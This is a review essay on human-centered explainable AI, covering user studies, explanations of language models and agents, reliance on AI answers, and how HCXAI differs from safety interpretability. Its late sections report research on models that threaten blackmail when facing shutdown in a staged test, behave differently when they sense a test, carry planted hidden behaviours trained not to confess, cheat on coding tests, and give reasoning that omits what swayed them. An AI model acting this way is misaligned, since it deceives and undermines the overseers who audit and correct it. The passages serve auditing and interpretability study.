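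Six of the 16 papers were about India and five covered several countries. Brazil, Colombia, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and the African continent had one each. Okolo and colleagues attribute India's lead to its many universities and corporate laboratories. Their search terms probably also raised India's count, because India, Kenya and South Africa were the only countries they searched for by name. The search could easily have missed a paper about loans in Brazil or hospitals in China, so 16 out of 18,000 understates the region's share.

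Of the 16 papers reviewed, 13 applied a technical method such as SHAP, and all 13 used at least some local data. Only three of the 16 engaged with the people the work was meant for, and one of those three was the reviewers' own interview study with community health workers in rural India. Only one of the 16 put a system into use.

Another was a tool for forecasting clothing sales, which IBM researchers in India developed with a fashion house. They treated designers and the buyers who decide what shops stock as separate groups of users, consulted both during development, and surveyed them afterward. Users reported that the tool made sales trends easier to understand. This process is close to the one Liao and colleagues recommend, and the project shows that such work can be done outside hospitals in wealthy countries.

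Most of the papers came from institutions in the Global South, and five of the six about India had authors based there, so foreign researchers' unfamiliarity with the places they studied doesn't fully explain the neglect. Using local data doesn't replace talking to local users, because a model of Kenyan loan requests trained entirely on Kenyan data can still produce a chart that borrowers there can't read.

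In *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people who build AI systems for social purposes, mostly about projects in the Global South. Most knew about explainable AI, but many did not use it in their work, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### Whether culture changes what people want explained

Narrow samples are a problem if people in different cultures want different explanations, and Peters and Carman argue that they probably do. They cite psychological studies in which Americans tended to explain behavior by a person's character or beliefs, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to social roles and circumstances. For example, an American might say that a nurse helped a patient because she wanted to, while a Korean might say that helping patients is her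 job. Other studies they cite found that Koreans preferred more context than Americans did when explaining behavior, and that Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations.

This is good evidence that people in different countries explain human behavior differently on average, but only indirect evidence about AI. Peters and Carman acknowledge that none of the 206 user studies compared the two kinds of explanation, and they warn against treating everyone in a country as alike. Like Miller's, their argument assumes that how people explain each other's behavior shows what explanations they want from a machine.

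The comparison is also loose. Peters and Carman classify feature importance as "internalist" because it describes what goes on inside the model, and 183 of the 206 papers tested explanations of this kind. But a feature list for a refused loan may include the applicant's low income, which is the sort of economic circumstance that the psychologists counted as external. Some of the alternatives Peters and Carman suggest change little except the wording. One explanation says a robot "knows" what a shape is because it "realizes" certain facts, and the alternative says the robot classifies the shape because that is its task when given those facts.

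*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) found that cultural background accounted for about 33% of the variation in how much capacity for influence participants wanted an ideal AI to have, but only 5% of the variation in how much they cared about controlling it. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Because the effect of culture varied so much between these two preferences, the results can't be used to predict how much culture matters for explanations.

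Researchers could test whether explanations affect people differently across countries by giving participants in several countries the same task and randomly assigning them different explanations. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a related design, in which 634 people from the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 from China chose between AI systems with different traits. The Chinese participants came from a different recruitment website, so differences between their choices and those of the other participants could partly reflect the website rather than the country. A study of explanations would need to measure understanding as well as preference, because people in two countries might prefer different explanations but learn equally well from both.

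### Why more user studies would not guarantee better explanations

Even allowing for the papers these searches missed, the counts are good evidence of neglect. Researchers have rarely studied users outside rich Western countries, and often haven't recorded where their participants live. But the counts don't measure how well an explanation works, whether or not anyone has tested it. Suh and colleagues gave a paper credit for including an experiment, whatever the result. A method that confused every participant would have counted as "validated", and so would the nutrition app's empty explanations, which convinced most people that they understood the app.

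The share of papers with human evaluation could rise to 100% without any explanation improving, because a single yes-or-no question about explainability is enough for a paper to count. A more useful review would record whether researchers recruited the intended users, gave them tasks with right answers, and compared the explanation with no explanation. Rong and colleagues stress the comparison with no explanation because, when a study compares explanations only with each other, one will always score best even if none of them helps. Suh and colleagues' 128 papers would be a good place to start, since a small team could read them all.

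## Explaining large language models to their users

The bank's scoring model, the sepsis alerts and the child welfare tool each do one job. A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and people use the same model to summarize contracts, answer medical questions and write programs. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes why this makes these models harder to explain.

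A full explanation of a chatbot's advice can require information from more than one company. For example, a clinic might put a chatbot online for its patients, using a language model trained by one company and instructions written by a second, which also connected the chatbot to a medical website. If the chatbot tells a patient with a fever to see a doctor within a day, explaining that advice fully would require information from both companies. The first can inspect the model but may never learn how the clinic uses it. The second knows the instructions but can't inspect the model if it can reach it only through an online service. The clinic may know very little about the model or the instructions.

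The chatbot can also answer the same question differently tomorrow, because it chooses words partly at random or because the first company has updated the model. Liao and Vaughan note that providers often don't disclose the details of updates. A patient who has learned when to trust the chatbot may have to relearn this without realizing it.

Finally, if the patient asks the chatbot why it gave this advice, it will immediately produce a fluent reason. When Liao and Vaughan asked ChatGPT such questions, its justifications often had little to do with how it had produced its answer. For example, it described what its recommendation was good for.

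### Four kinds of information

Liao and Vaughan group the existing ways of informing people about a model into four approaches. In the clinic's case, they might serve these people:

| Approach | Who could use it | What it could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Model reporting | The second company; auditors | What the model is for and how its provider trained it |
| Evaluation results | The second company; the clinic; auditors | How often it makes mistakes on a given task |
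| Explanations | Engineers looking for faults; patients checking advice | What an answer was based on |
| Communicating uncertainty | Patients; doctors | Whether to double-check an answer |

Model reporting usually means a model card, which lists a model's inputs, outputs, training data and intended uses. Providers of language models struggle to fill one in because almost any text can be an input. Many give sample prompts and responses instead, but Liao and Vaughan warn that handpicked samples can mislead people. They also want providers to describe the training that makes a model safer or more helpful, because it affects much of what users see. Even a thorough model card would leave out the instructions that another company adds when it builds a chatbot on the model, so the chatbot needs its own documentation.

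Evaluation results have a similar problem. A developer could use scores from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, to choose between models, but the clinic could learn little from them about how its chatbot handles fevers. Liao and Vaughan therefore distinguish between testing the original model, the adapted model and the finished application. An auditor checking the clinic should test the chatbot that patients use and find out whether the test questions appeared in the training data, because the model may have learned the answers.

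Older explanation methods don't transfer easily to large language models. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, but it is hard to build a simple imitation of a system that can write three paragraphs on any subject. If an application searches the web before it answers, Liao and Vaughan suggest treating links to the pages it used as a form of explanation. However, a link explains an answer only if the answer drew on that page, and they cite a study which found that AI search engines often made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations.

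*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) distinguishes truthfulness from faithfulness and plausibility. Suppose a chatbot says a patient should see a doctor because her fever has lasted five days. This reason is truthful if a five-day fever is grounds for seeing a doctor, but faithful only if the fever's length influenced the model's output. A medical textbook can confirm that the reason is truthful, but not that it is faithful.

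Uncertainty looks easier to communicate because a language model already calculates a probability for each word. The trouble is that these are probabilities of wording. Suppose a model is about to name a condition and gives "heart attack" a probability of 45%, "myocardial infarction" 45% and "stroke" 10%. It seems unsure, but the first two mean the same thing:

$$P(\text{heart attack, in any wording}) = 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90$$

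The probability a language model assigns to an answer describes how likely the model is to give that answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right. Liao and Vaughan report a study of 30 programmers in which highlighting the least probable pieces of generated code brought little benefit. Highlighting the pieces that programmers were most likely to edit, as predicted by a second model trained on earlier edits, helped them work more efficiently because it showed them where to look.

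By 2025, reviewers had cataloged methods for explaining language models, the people who might need explanations, and ways to evaluate them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* still found a lack of work that started from the audience.

### Questions about a system that writes code

One early study started with the users. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff at a large technology company. Each workshop covered one use: translating code into another programming language, completing unfinished code, or turning a plain-English request into code. Participants saw real output from AI tools, including a translation with a subtle bug, then wrote down what Alex, an imaginary engineer, would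 want to know. The researchers sorted these questions using the XAI question bank and Lim and Dey's older categories.

| Category, most frequent first | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | How specific does the input need to be to get a good output? |
| Output | Will there be automated tests generated? |
| How (overall) | How exactly does it generate code? |
| Performance | How correct is the translation guaranteed to be? |
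| How to | How can I get the AI to write more efficient code? |
| Control | Can I tune the translation? |
| Why / why not | Why didn't my input work? |
| Data | What data was this trained on? |
| System requirements and impact | What are the hardware requirements? |
| Limitations | What scenarios does it cover or not cover? |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? |

Questions about input made up about 16% of the total. In the original question bank, "input" meant training data, because the user of a classifier rarely decides what goes into it; a loan officer, for example, can't choose an applicant's income. A programmer using a code generator chooses every word of the request and can try again if the result is bad. Liao and Vaughan conclude from this study that people want explanations of code generators mostly to help them write better prompts.

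"Why" came only seventh, although the IBM designers often ranked it first. The comparison is loose, because Sun and colleagues counted questions, while the IBM designers gave their priorities. Timing probably matters too, since Sun and colleagues' participants were new to the tool, and the IBM designers said that questions about output came up mainly at the start. An engineer who had used the tool for a month might ask "why" more often.

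Sun and colleagues list input, control, limitations and system requirements as categories that were not prominent in the question bank. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the bank already covered how users could change a system, in its "Others" group, and known limitations, in its performance questions.

The researchers also showed participants mock-ups of four features. Participants thought a wavy underline beneath uncertain lines of code would be useful but insufficient. They wanted to see alternatives, learn why the model was uncertain and test the line on the spot. One participant suggested reminding the user which part of the request a line came from. When asked about their teammates' use of the AI, some wanted to know whether a person or the AI had written each piece of code. For documentation, participants most often requested examples and tutorials, which fits Liao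 and Vaughan's view that a static card isn't enough.

None of the 43 participants used these features on real work, and 40 had worked with AI before. Code generators have also improved greatly since 2022, so engineers may now worry less about phrasing a request and more about checking a long result.

### Explaining around a model that stays closed

*Explainable AI Reloaded* opens with a test in which Ehsan and Riedl asked ChatGPT to summarize a research paper, as a student might for homework. ChatGPT made up the authors and publication details. Ehsan and Riedl spotted the false names immediately because they had written the paper, but the first author almost missed that the summary gave their framework three dimensions (social, technical and cultural) instead of two.

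Ehsan and Riedl argue that looking inside the model would not have helped Nadeem. The companies behind the most popular chatbots keep the weights on their own servers, and even with access, he would have to interpret hundreds of billions of numbers. Researchers have tried to describe what activates individual neurons, but Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing that neuron 2142 had activated would help a student.

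They propose three alternatives: social transparency, probing the model's behavior from the outside, and revealing seams. For Nadeem, social transparency might mean seeing a classmate's note that ChatGPT had invented references in her essay. The note would make him more careful, but it wouldn't show him which sentences of his own summary were wrong.

Probing with easier questions would help more. If he asked who wrote the paper, he could check a library catalog, find that the names were false, and have good reason to doubt the rest. Ehsan and Riedl report that generating such questions has made users better at judging whether to trust an answer. The method still depends on asking about the right things, since checking the names would not have revealed the extra dimension if they had been correct.

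A useful seam, or limitation to show users, would be that a chatbot can write a reference without looking it up. Users who know this can check a chatbot's summary by opening the paper themselves, which is better than any explanation of the summary.

Their evidence for social transparency is weaker than they suggest. They write that it "helped people calibrate their trust", but the pricing study they cite had no correct price, so it couldn't show this.

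The argument about access also has limits, because researchers can inspect open models, and Liao and Vaughan noted in 2023 that efforts to build them were growing. Ehsan and Riedl's better point is that most users couldn't do anything with the details. The details could still help Nadeem indirectly, because an engineer who understands why a model invents references might be able to fix the problem.

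### When a model explains itself

Nadeem could also ask ChatGPT why it wrote what it did. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, a paper for the fourth HCXAI workshop, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reply would not explain the model. When a user asks "why?", the model runs again and predicts text that suits the question. It does not look up the training data, weights or internal activity behind its first answer. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

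The argument depends on that "if". Most language models are transformers, which produce each new word using internal results already calculated for the earlier words. Some trace of how the model produced its first answer may therefore be available when it writes the second. Sarkar also cites a study in which models' own lists of important words performed about as well as LIME's. Sarkar's title is too absolute, and researchers have to test how closely a model's account matches its behavior.

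Liao and Vaughan reproduce one such test, which Bubeck and colleagues ran on an early version of GPT-4. It works like this:

1. The researcher asks for a Portuguese translation of "The doctor is here". Portuguese has a male and a female noun for "doctor", and GPT-4 uses the male one.
2. The researcher asks why. GPT-4 replies that the English doesn't specify a gender and that the default form in Portuguese is usually masculine.
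3. The researcher asks which professions have a feminine default. GPT-4's list includes "teacher".
4. In a new session, the researcher asks for a translation of "The teacher is here". According to its own list, GPT-4 should use the female noun. It uses the male one, and again says that the default is masculine.

Anyone who relied on the list would have predicted the wrong translation. But GPT-4 gave the same reason for both translations, and only the list conflicts with them, so the list may have been the mistake. That makes the test weaker evidence of unfaithful explanation than it first appears. It is also a single example, from a version of GPT-4 that no longer exists.

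A better way to test a model's explanation is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the explanation includes it. Liao and Vaughan describe a study in which researchers added a bias to the prompt. The bias strongly affected the model's answers, but its written reasoning consistently omitted the bias.

In a hypothetical test, researchers ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Thirty answers change to B. Because the model's answers are partly random, the researchers repeat the original questions without the remark, and four change to B. The remark therefore probably caused about 26 of the 30 changes. If only six of the 30 written explanations mention the remark, at least about 20 leave out something that changed the answer.

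Failing this test shows that the stated reasoning is incomplete, while passing it would show only that the model disclosed this particular influence. Incomplete reasoning can still help produce the answer, because a model that writes its reasoning first predicts its answer from text that includes that reasoning. This matters to users and to safety researchers who monitor such reasoning.

Liao and Vaughan want researchers to work out how faithful an explanation must be for a given purpose. An engineer debugging a clinic's chatbot needs a much closer match to how the model actually works than someone asking a chatbot to suggest a film.

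Sarkar's account of what users need is more convincing than his claim of impossibility. If an AI tool writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and much less how the language model chose it. The user can check an explanation of what the formula does against the spreadsheet. A model's arguments for and against its own answer can also make people think, as long as nobody mistakes them for a report on how the model works.

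Asking a model to confirm its own output is much riskier. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were in legal databases. This answer was a second false claim rather than an explanation of the first, but it shows why a model's confirmation of its own output adds so little evidence. A search of the databases would have shown that the cases did not exist.

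Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. The paper doesn't test this disclaimer. A warning was not enough for most of the law students in the bail experiment, so a disclaimer alone may have little effect.

In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) give language models the safer task of putting the results of other explanation methods into plain language. A method such as SHAP supplies the facts about a credit model, and the language model rewords them for the applicant. The rewording can still introduce mistakes, but someone can check it against the original figures.

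### Agents that act over many steps

Suppose the clinic's chatbot can also book appointments. It reads a patient's message, searches for a doctor, checks two calendars, cancels an earlier appointment and books a new one. The patient may want to know why it chose this doctor, why it canceled anything, and whether she can undo it. An explanation of its final message would answer none of these questions.

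Liao and Vaughan wrote in 2023 that if a language model buys something through a shopping service, an explanation may have to cover the model, the service and how the two interacted. The shopper might need to know which products the service had in stock, what they cost, and how the model came to request one of them.

Long tasks also make checking harder. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes 20 steps without one is

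$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

About a third of such tasks would contain a mistake somewhere, and the last message might not reveal it.

Ehsan and Riedl point out that when developers build a system from several parts, people can inspect what goes into and out of each part, even if they can't see inside the language model itself. For the clinic, this would mean a log of the agent's searches, the calendars it read and the appointments it changed. Ordinary software can keep this log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It would show that the agent canceled the earlier appointment, but not why. If the agent adds a reason, users need to treat it as cautiously as any other self-explanation.

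The timing of an explanation also matters, because a patient can ignore bad advice after reading the explanation but may not be able to get a canceled appointment back. The agent should therefore ask her permission before canceling it. These design ideas are reasonable, but researchers still need to test whether people read an agent's logs and notice the mistakes in them.

### Which displays help people judge an answer

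Researchers have tested displays for single answers more thoroughly. The simplest display is the wording of the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The rate for the neutral "I would answer it's" was also 68%, so people treated an unhedged answer much like a fairly confident one. The percentages are multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

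Wording strongly affects how much people rely on a model, but it improves their reliance only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. If the model hedged every answer, people would reject the good ones too. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) poses a closely related question in its title.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues write that some kinds of information helped in earlier experiments on uncertainty and others did not. In one of these experiments, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and others tested expressions of uncertainty in an AI search engine. Participants rarely clicked on the links to sources.

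For the 2025 paper, the researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in nine of them. Participants then retried the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that questioning a chatbot can make people surer of an answer without improving it.

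In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from an imaginary system called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose obscure questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Participants' average accuracy | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
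|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.61 |

Explanations led people to follow Theta's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to follow right ones. The increase for right answers was not significant by itself, but the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, as appropriate reliance requires.

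The best display also depends on how often the system is right. With Theta, which was right half the time, sources alone did best. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 69% with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Showing both would be better than showing sources alone if the system were right more than about 57% of the time. These estimates are rough because people might check a more accurate system less often.

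Sources also raised confidence when it should have stayed low. Participants who saw a wrong answer with sources were right only 31.8% of the time, but they were more confident than those who saw a wrong answer alone. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they had not, though this difference may partly reflect who chose to click. The links in the study were also real and relevant, which users of actual AI search engines can't assume.

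Contradictions in the explanations helped some people notice mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. A tool that pointed out contradictions would be worth testing, but it wouldn't help with explanations that were consistent but wrong.

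He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested whether a chatbot's sources help users more when they are displayed more visibly. The 372 participants wrote short essays on policy questions with a chatbot that showed its sources in a collapsible list, on cards that opened when the pointer passed over a citation, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar next to the matching text. The type of display had no significant effect on trust, confidence or how transparent the chatbot seemed. Participants opened sources to read them most often with the collapsible list, even though it hid them until someone clicked.

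A language model then scored the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar's score started 0.36 points below the collapsible list's but gained 0.02 points for each citation the chatbot provided, so the two would be level at about 18 citations, though the exact figure could differ because the coefficients are rounded. Participants saw about 26 citations on average. However, people who asked the chatbot for more probably received more citations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants also had to cite at least four sources, unlike most chatbot users.

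He and Liu compared ways of displaying sources but had no group that saw no sources, and they didn't report how often people accepted right and wrong claims. Their results may help a designer arrange a long list of citations but don't show that any arrangement improves reliance. Of the displays that researchers deliberately varied in these two experiments, only the links in Kim and colleagues' study made people more selective about which answers to follow. Explanations made people more confident and more likely to agree, but didn't clearly improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

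## How the agenda differs from interpretability research for AI safety

HCXAI researchers study language models because people have to decide whether to act on the answers. Many AI safety researchers study the same models because they fear that a model could deceive people or pursue a goal its developers never intended, without any sign of this in its answers. One of their main approaches is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal computations that produce a neural network's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers specify the learning process but not what the model learns.

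### One model, two sets of questions

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to recommend treatments based on patients' records, and it recommends company A's drug for a patient with high blood pressure. The clinician wants to know whether the model accounted for the patient's weak kidneys, what the alternatives are, and what would change the recommendation. A safety auditor wants to know about the model's general behavior, including whether it favors company A's drug regardless of the patient, agrees with any doctor who sounds confident, and behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

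Explanations of single recommendations could satisfy the clinician and still hide what the auditor is looking for. Say that company A's drug and a rival are equally good for 1,000 patients. An unbiased model would recommend each about half the time, but this one recommends company A's drug to 600. A clinician with ten of these patients would see it about six times. An unbiased model would produce six or more out of ten in 38% of such samples, so she has no reason to be suspicious, and every recommendation is medically sound. With all 1,000 records, the auditor could be almost certain of the bias, because an unbiased model's total would typically fall within a few multiples of

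$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 16$$

of 500.

The auditor could find this bias by counting the model's outputs, without looking inside the model. But counting won't help if he never thinks to compare manufacturers, or if the model shows no bias whenever a prompt looks like a test. Safety researchers hope to find such cases by examining a model's internals.

| | HCXAI | Interpretability for AI safety |
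|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Clinicians, patients and others who use a system or live with its decisions | Researchers, developers and auditors |
| What they want explained | A recommendation, and the system and organization around it | The model's internal computations, and tendencies its answers may not reveal |
| What counts as success | People understand more or decide better | The finding matches the computation and helps someone predict, detect or change behavior |
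| What failure looks like | The clinician follows bad advice or rejects good advice | The auditor passes a dangerous model as safe |
| Who pays and publishes | Universities and technology companies; HCI conferences such as CHI | AI companies and charities worried about catastrophic risk; company websites, forums and machine learning conferences |

The columns overlap somewhat. HCXAI researchers count auditors among their stakeholders, and the people Liao and colleagues surveyed thought faithfulness mattered most for auditing.

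### Reading words from inside a model

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment it processes. A series of layers reads and updates this list, and the final version determines what the model writes next. A human reader can't make sense of the earlier versions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens for translating them into words.

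They measured how a small change to the numbers at one layer would change the numbers at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They then averaged the results over 1,000 samples of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. To read a new list, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The top-scoring words are those the model has become more likely to output, now or later, across many contexts, though it may never output them in this one.

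Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the lens partway through. This could have been a by-product with no effect on the answer, so the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to "6". The swap is much better evidence than the word list alone because it shows that the model used the pattern.

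The researchers also removed the strongest of these patterns throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so the lens misses most of it. The lens also covers only concepts that a single vocabulary entry can express, and its output is mostly noise for about the first third of the layers.

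In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and had the means to blackmail him. It never blackmailed him. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. If signs of a test affected the treatment model in a similar way, the auditor's count of recommendations could be falsely reassuring.

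In another example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger, and the words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while Claude was still reading the message. If the same words appeared in the treatment model and it then recommended the dose without comment, the auditor would have a serious finding. The clinician would be better served by a warning in the answer that included the dose limit and the reason for it, since she could get neither from the word "dangerous".

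Anthropic wrote that people can usually read only what a model writes, though the model does much of its reasoning without writing it out. If so, a laboratory that monitors only written reasoning could miss a harmful plan.

### Searching for planted behavior

Testing whether tools for examining a model's internals help an auditor requires models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is deferring to users even when they are wrong, which in a hospital would mean endorsing a doctor's mistaken choice of drug. The researchers planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

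The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading or altering the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped somewhat on models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with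 chat alone. Steering the internals toward honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into features that researchers can label, did help the agent find one behavior, skepticism about AI regulation. Among models with the easiest combination of training methods, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with the autoencoder, and in 15 with a prompting tool.

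The agent also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Auditors, like other users, need output they can interpret. HCXAI researchers would recognize the problem, because data scientists had the same trouble with accurate charts.

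*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for internal methods. Researchers planted three objectives in two language models, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand. They found internal features that identified the objectives, and suppressing these features reduced the planted behavior from 100% to zero. However, they ranked the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that did not, so the hospital's auditor could copy this method only if he already suspected that the model favored a manufacturer.

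### How the communities separated

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability." Chris Olah coined it in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from methods that highlight the pixels that mattered to a prediction. In the narrow sense, the term covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. Researchers also use it for any study of a model's internals, for the work of one community, and even for all interpretability research.

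Interpretability researchers in AI safety turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the internals of such models since at least 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. They complained that the newcomers reinvented known methods. Many newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by arguments that AI threatened human existence. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, online forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider safety community opposed publishing at all because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

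Funding reinforced the separation and later helped to blur it. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite these grants as one reason established researchers began to adopt the label too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes a clash but concludes that it led to productive dialogue.

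This quarrel was between two groups who both look inside language models, so it doesn't explain their distance from HCI, which began earlier. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretable machine learning, summarizes a citation analysis of 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. The analysis found nine distinct research communities and listed interaction design separately from the researchers who build explanations of classifiers. Because the analysis predates Olah's term, it can't show how often today's safety researchers and HCXAI researchers cite each other.

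Companies have funded both programs, but for different purposes. IBM researchers built the question bank and Google researchers developed the pathology assistant, and both teams were studying how to make products useful. All but one of the *AuditBench* researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and their audits were meant to reveal whether a model is safe to deploy.

### Are internal findings useful to anyone?

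A common criticism of mechanistic interpretability is that its researchers describe a model's internals without checking whether anybody can use the description. Some researchers within the field make this criticism too. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that conferences reward new methods without requiring researchers to show practical benefit. Like Ehsan and Riedl, they propose to judge research by its "actionability", and they want researchers to say who could act on a finding. They note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels activate.

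Orgad and colleagues point to a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models more effectively than interpretability methods did. Reviews from a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability are weaker evidence of how practical the field is. There, 21.8% of submissions were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer, but the workshop probably attracted unusually practical papers, and a paper could pass review without any test on users.

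*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested usefulness in a way an HCXAI researcher might have chosen. An AI agent looked for odd behavior in language models' ordinary responses, edited the prompt, and measured whether the behavior changed. For example, the Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 responses.

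A second agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the behavior. This is the "what if" question from the question bank, which the clinician asks when she wonders whether the model would recommend another drug if the patient's kidneys were healthy. Three tools that read the model's internals did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. One tool described the internals in writing, but for edits that did change the behavior, its descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

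The result held for two models and three families of predicting agents. It doesn't cover methods that alter a model's internals, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", because Karvonen and colleagues allowed only methods that read them. They also acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its result.

Some safety researchers have responded by changing how they judge their own work. Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team shifted from reverse-engineering whole models to working on safety problems where it can measure progress with "proxy tasks", smaller tests that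 stand in for the real goal. One such task could be to find favoritism toward company A that was planted in a model.

The shift has critics. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's original post, argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a fair defense of exploratory research, but it is not a reason for a hospital to rely on the results yet. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to measuring success by whether a chosen metric improves. Some evidence supports this worry. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had all helped to find planted behaviors in earlier studies, but they did not help with behaviors that arose naturally.

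A proxy task also needn't involve the people who will use the result. *Position* notes that explaining for a stated goal is standard in HCI but often missing from machine learning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), though, lists HCI questions among the field's unsolved problems, such as how to make a model's mechanisms understandable to non-experts and how transparency could help users calibrate their trust.

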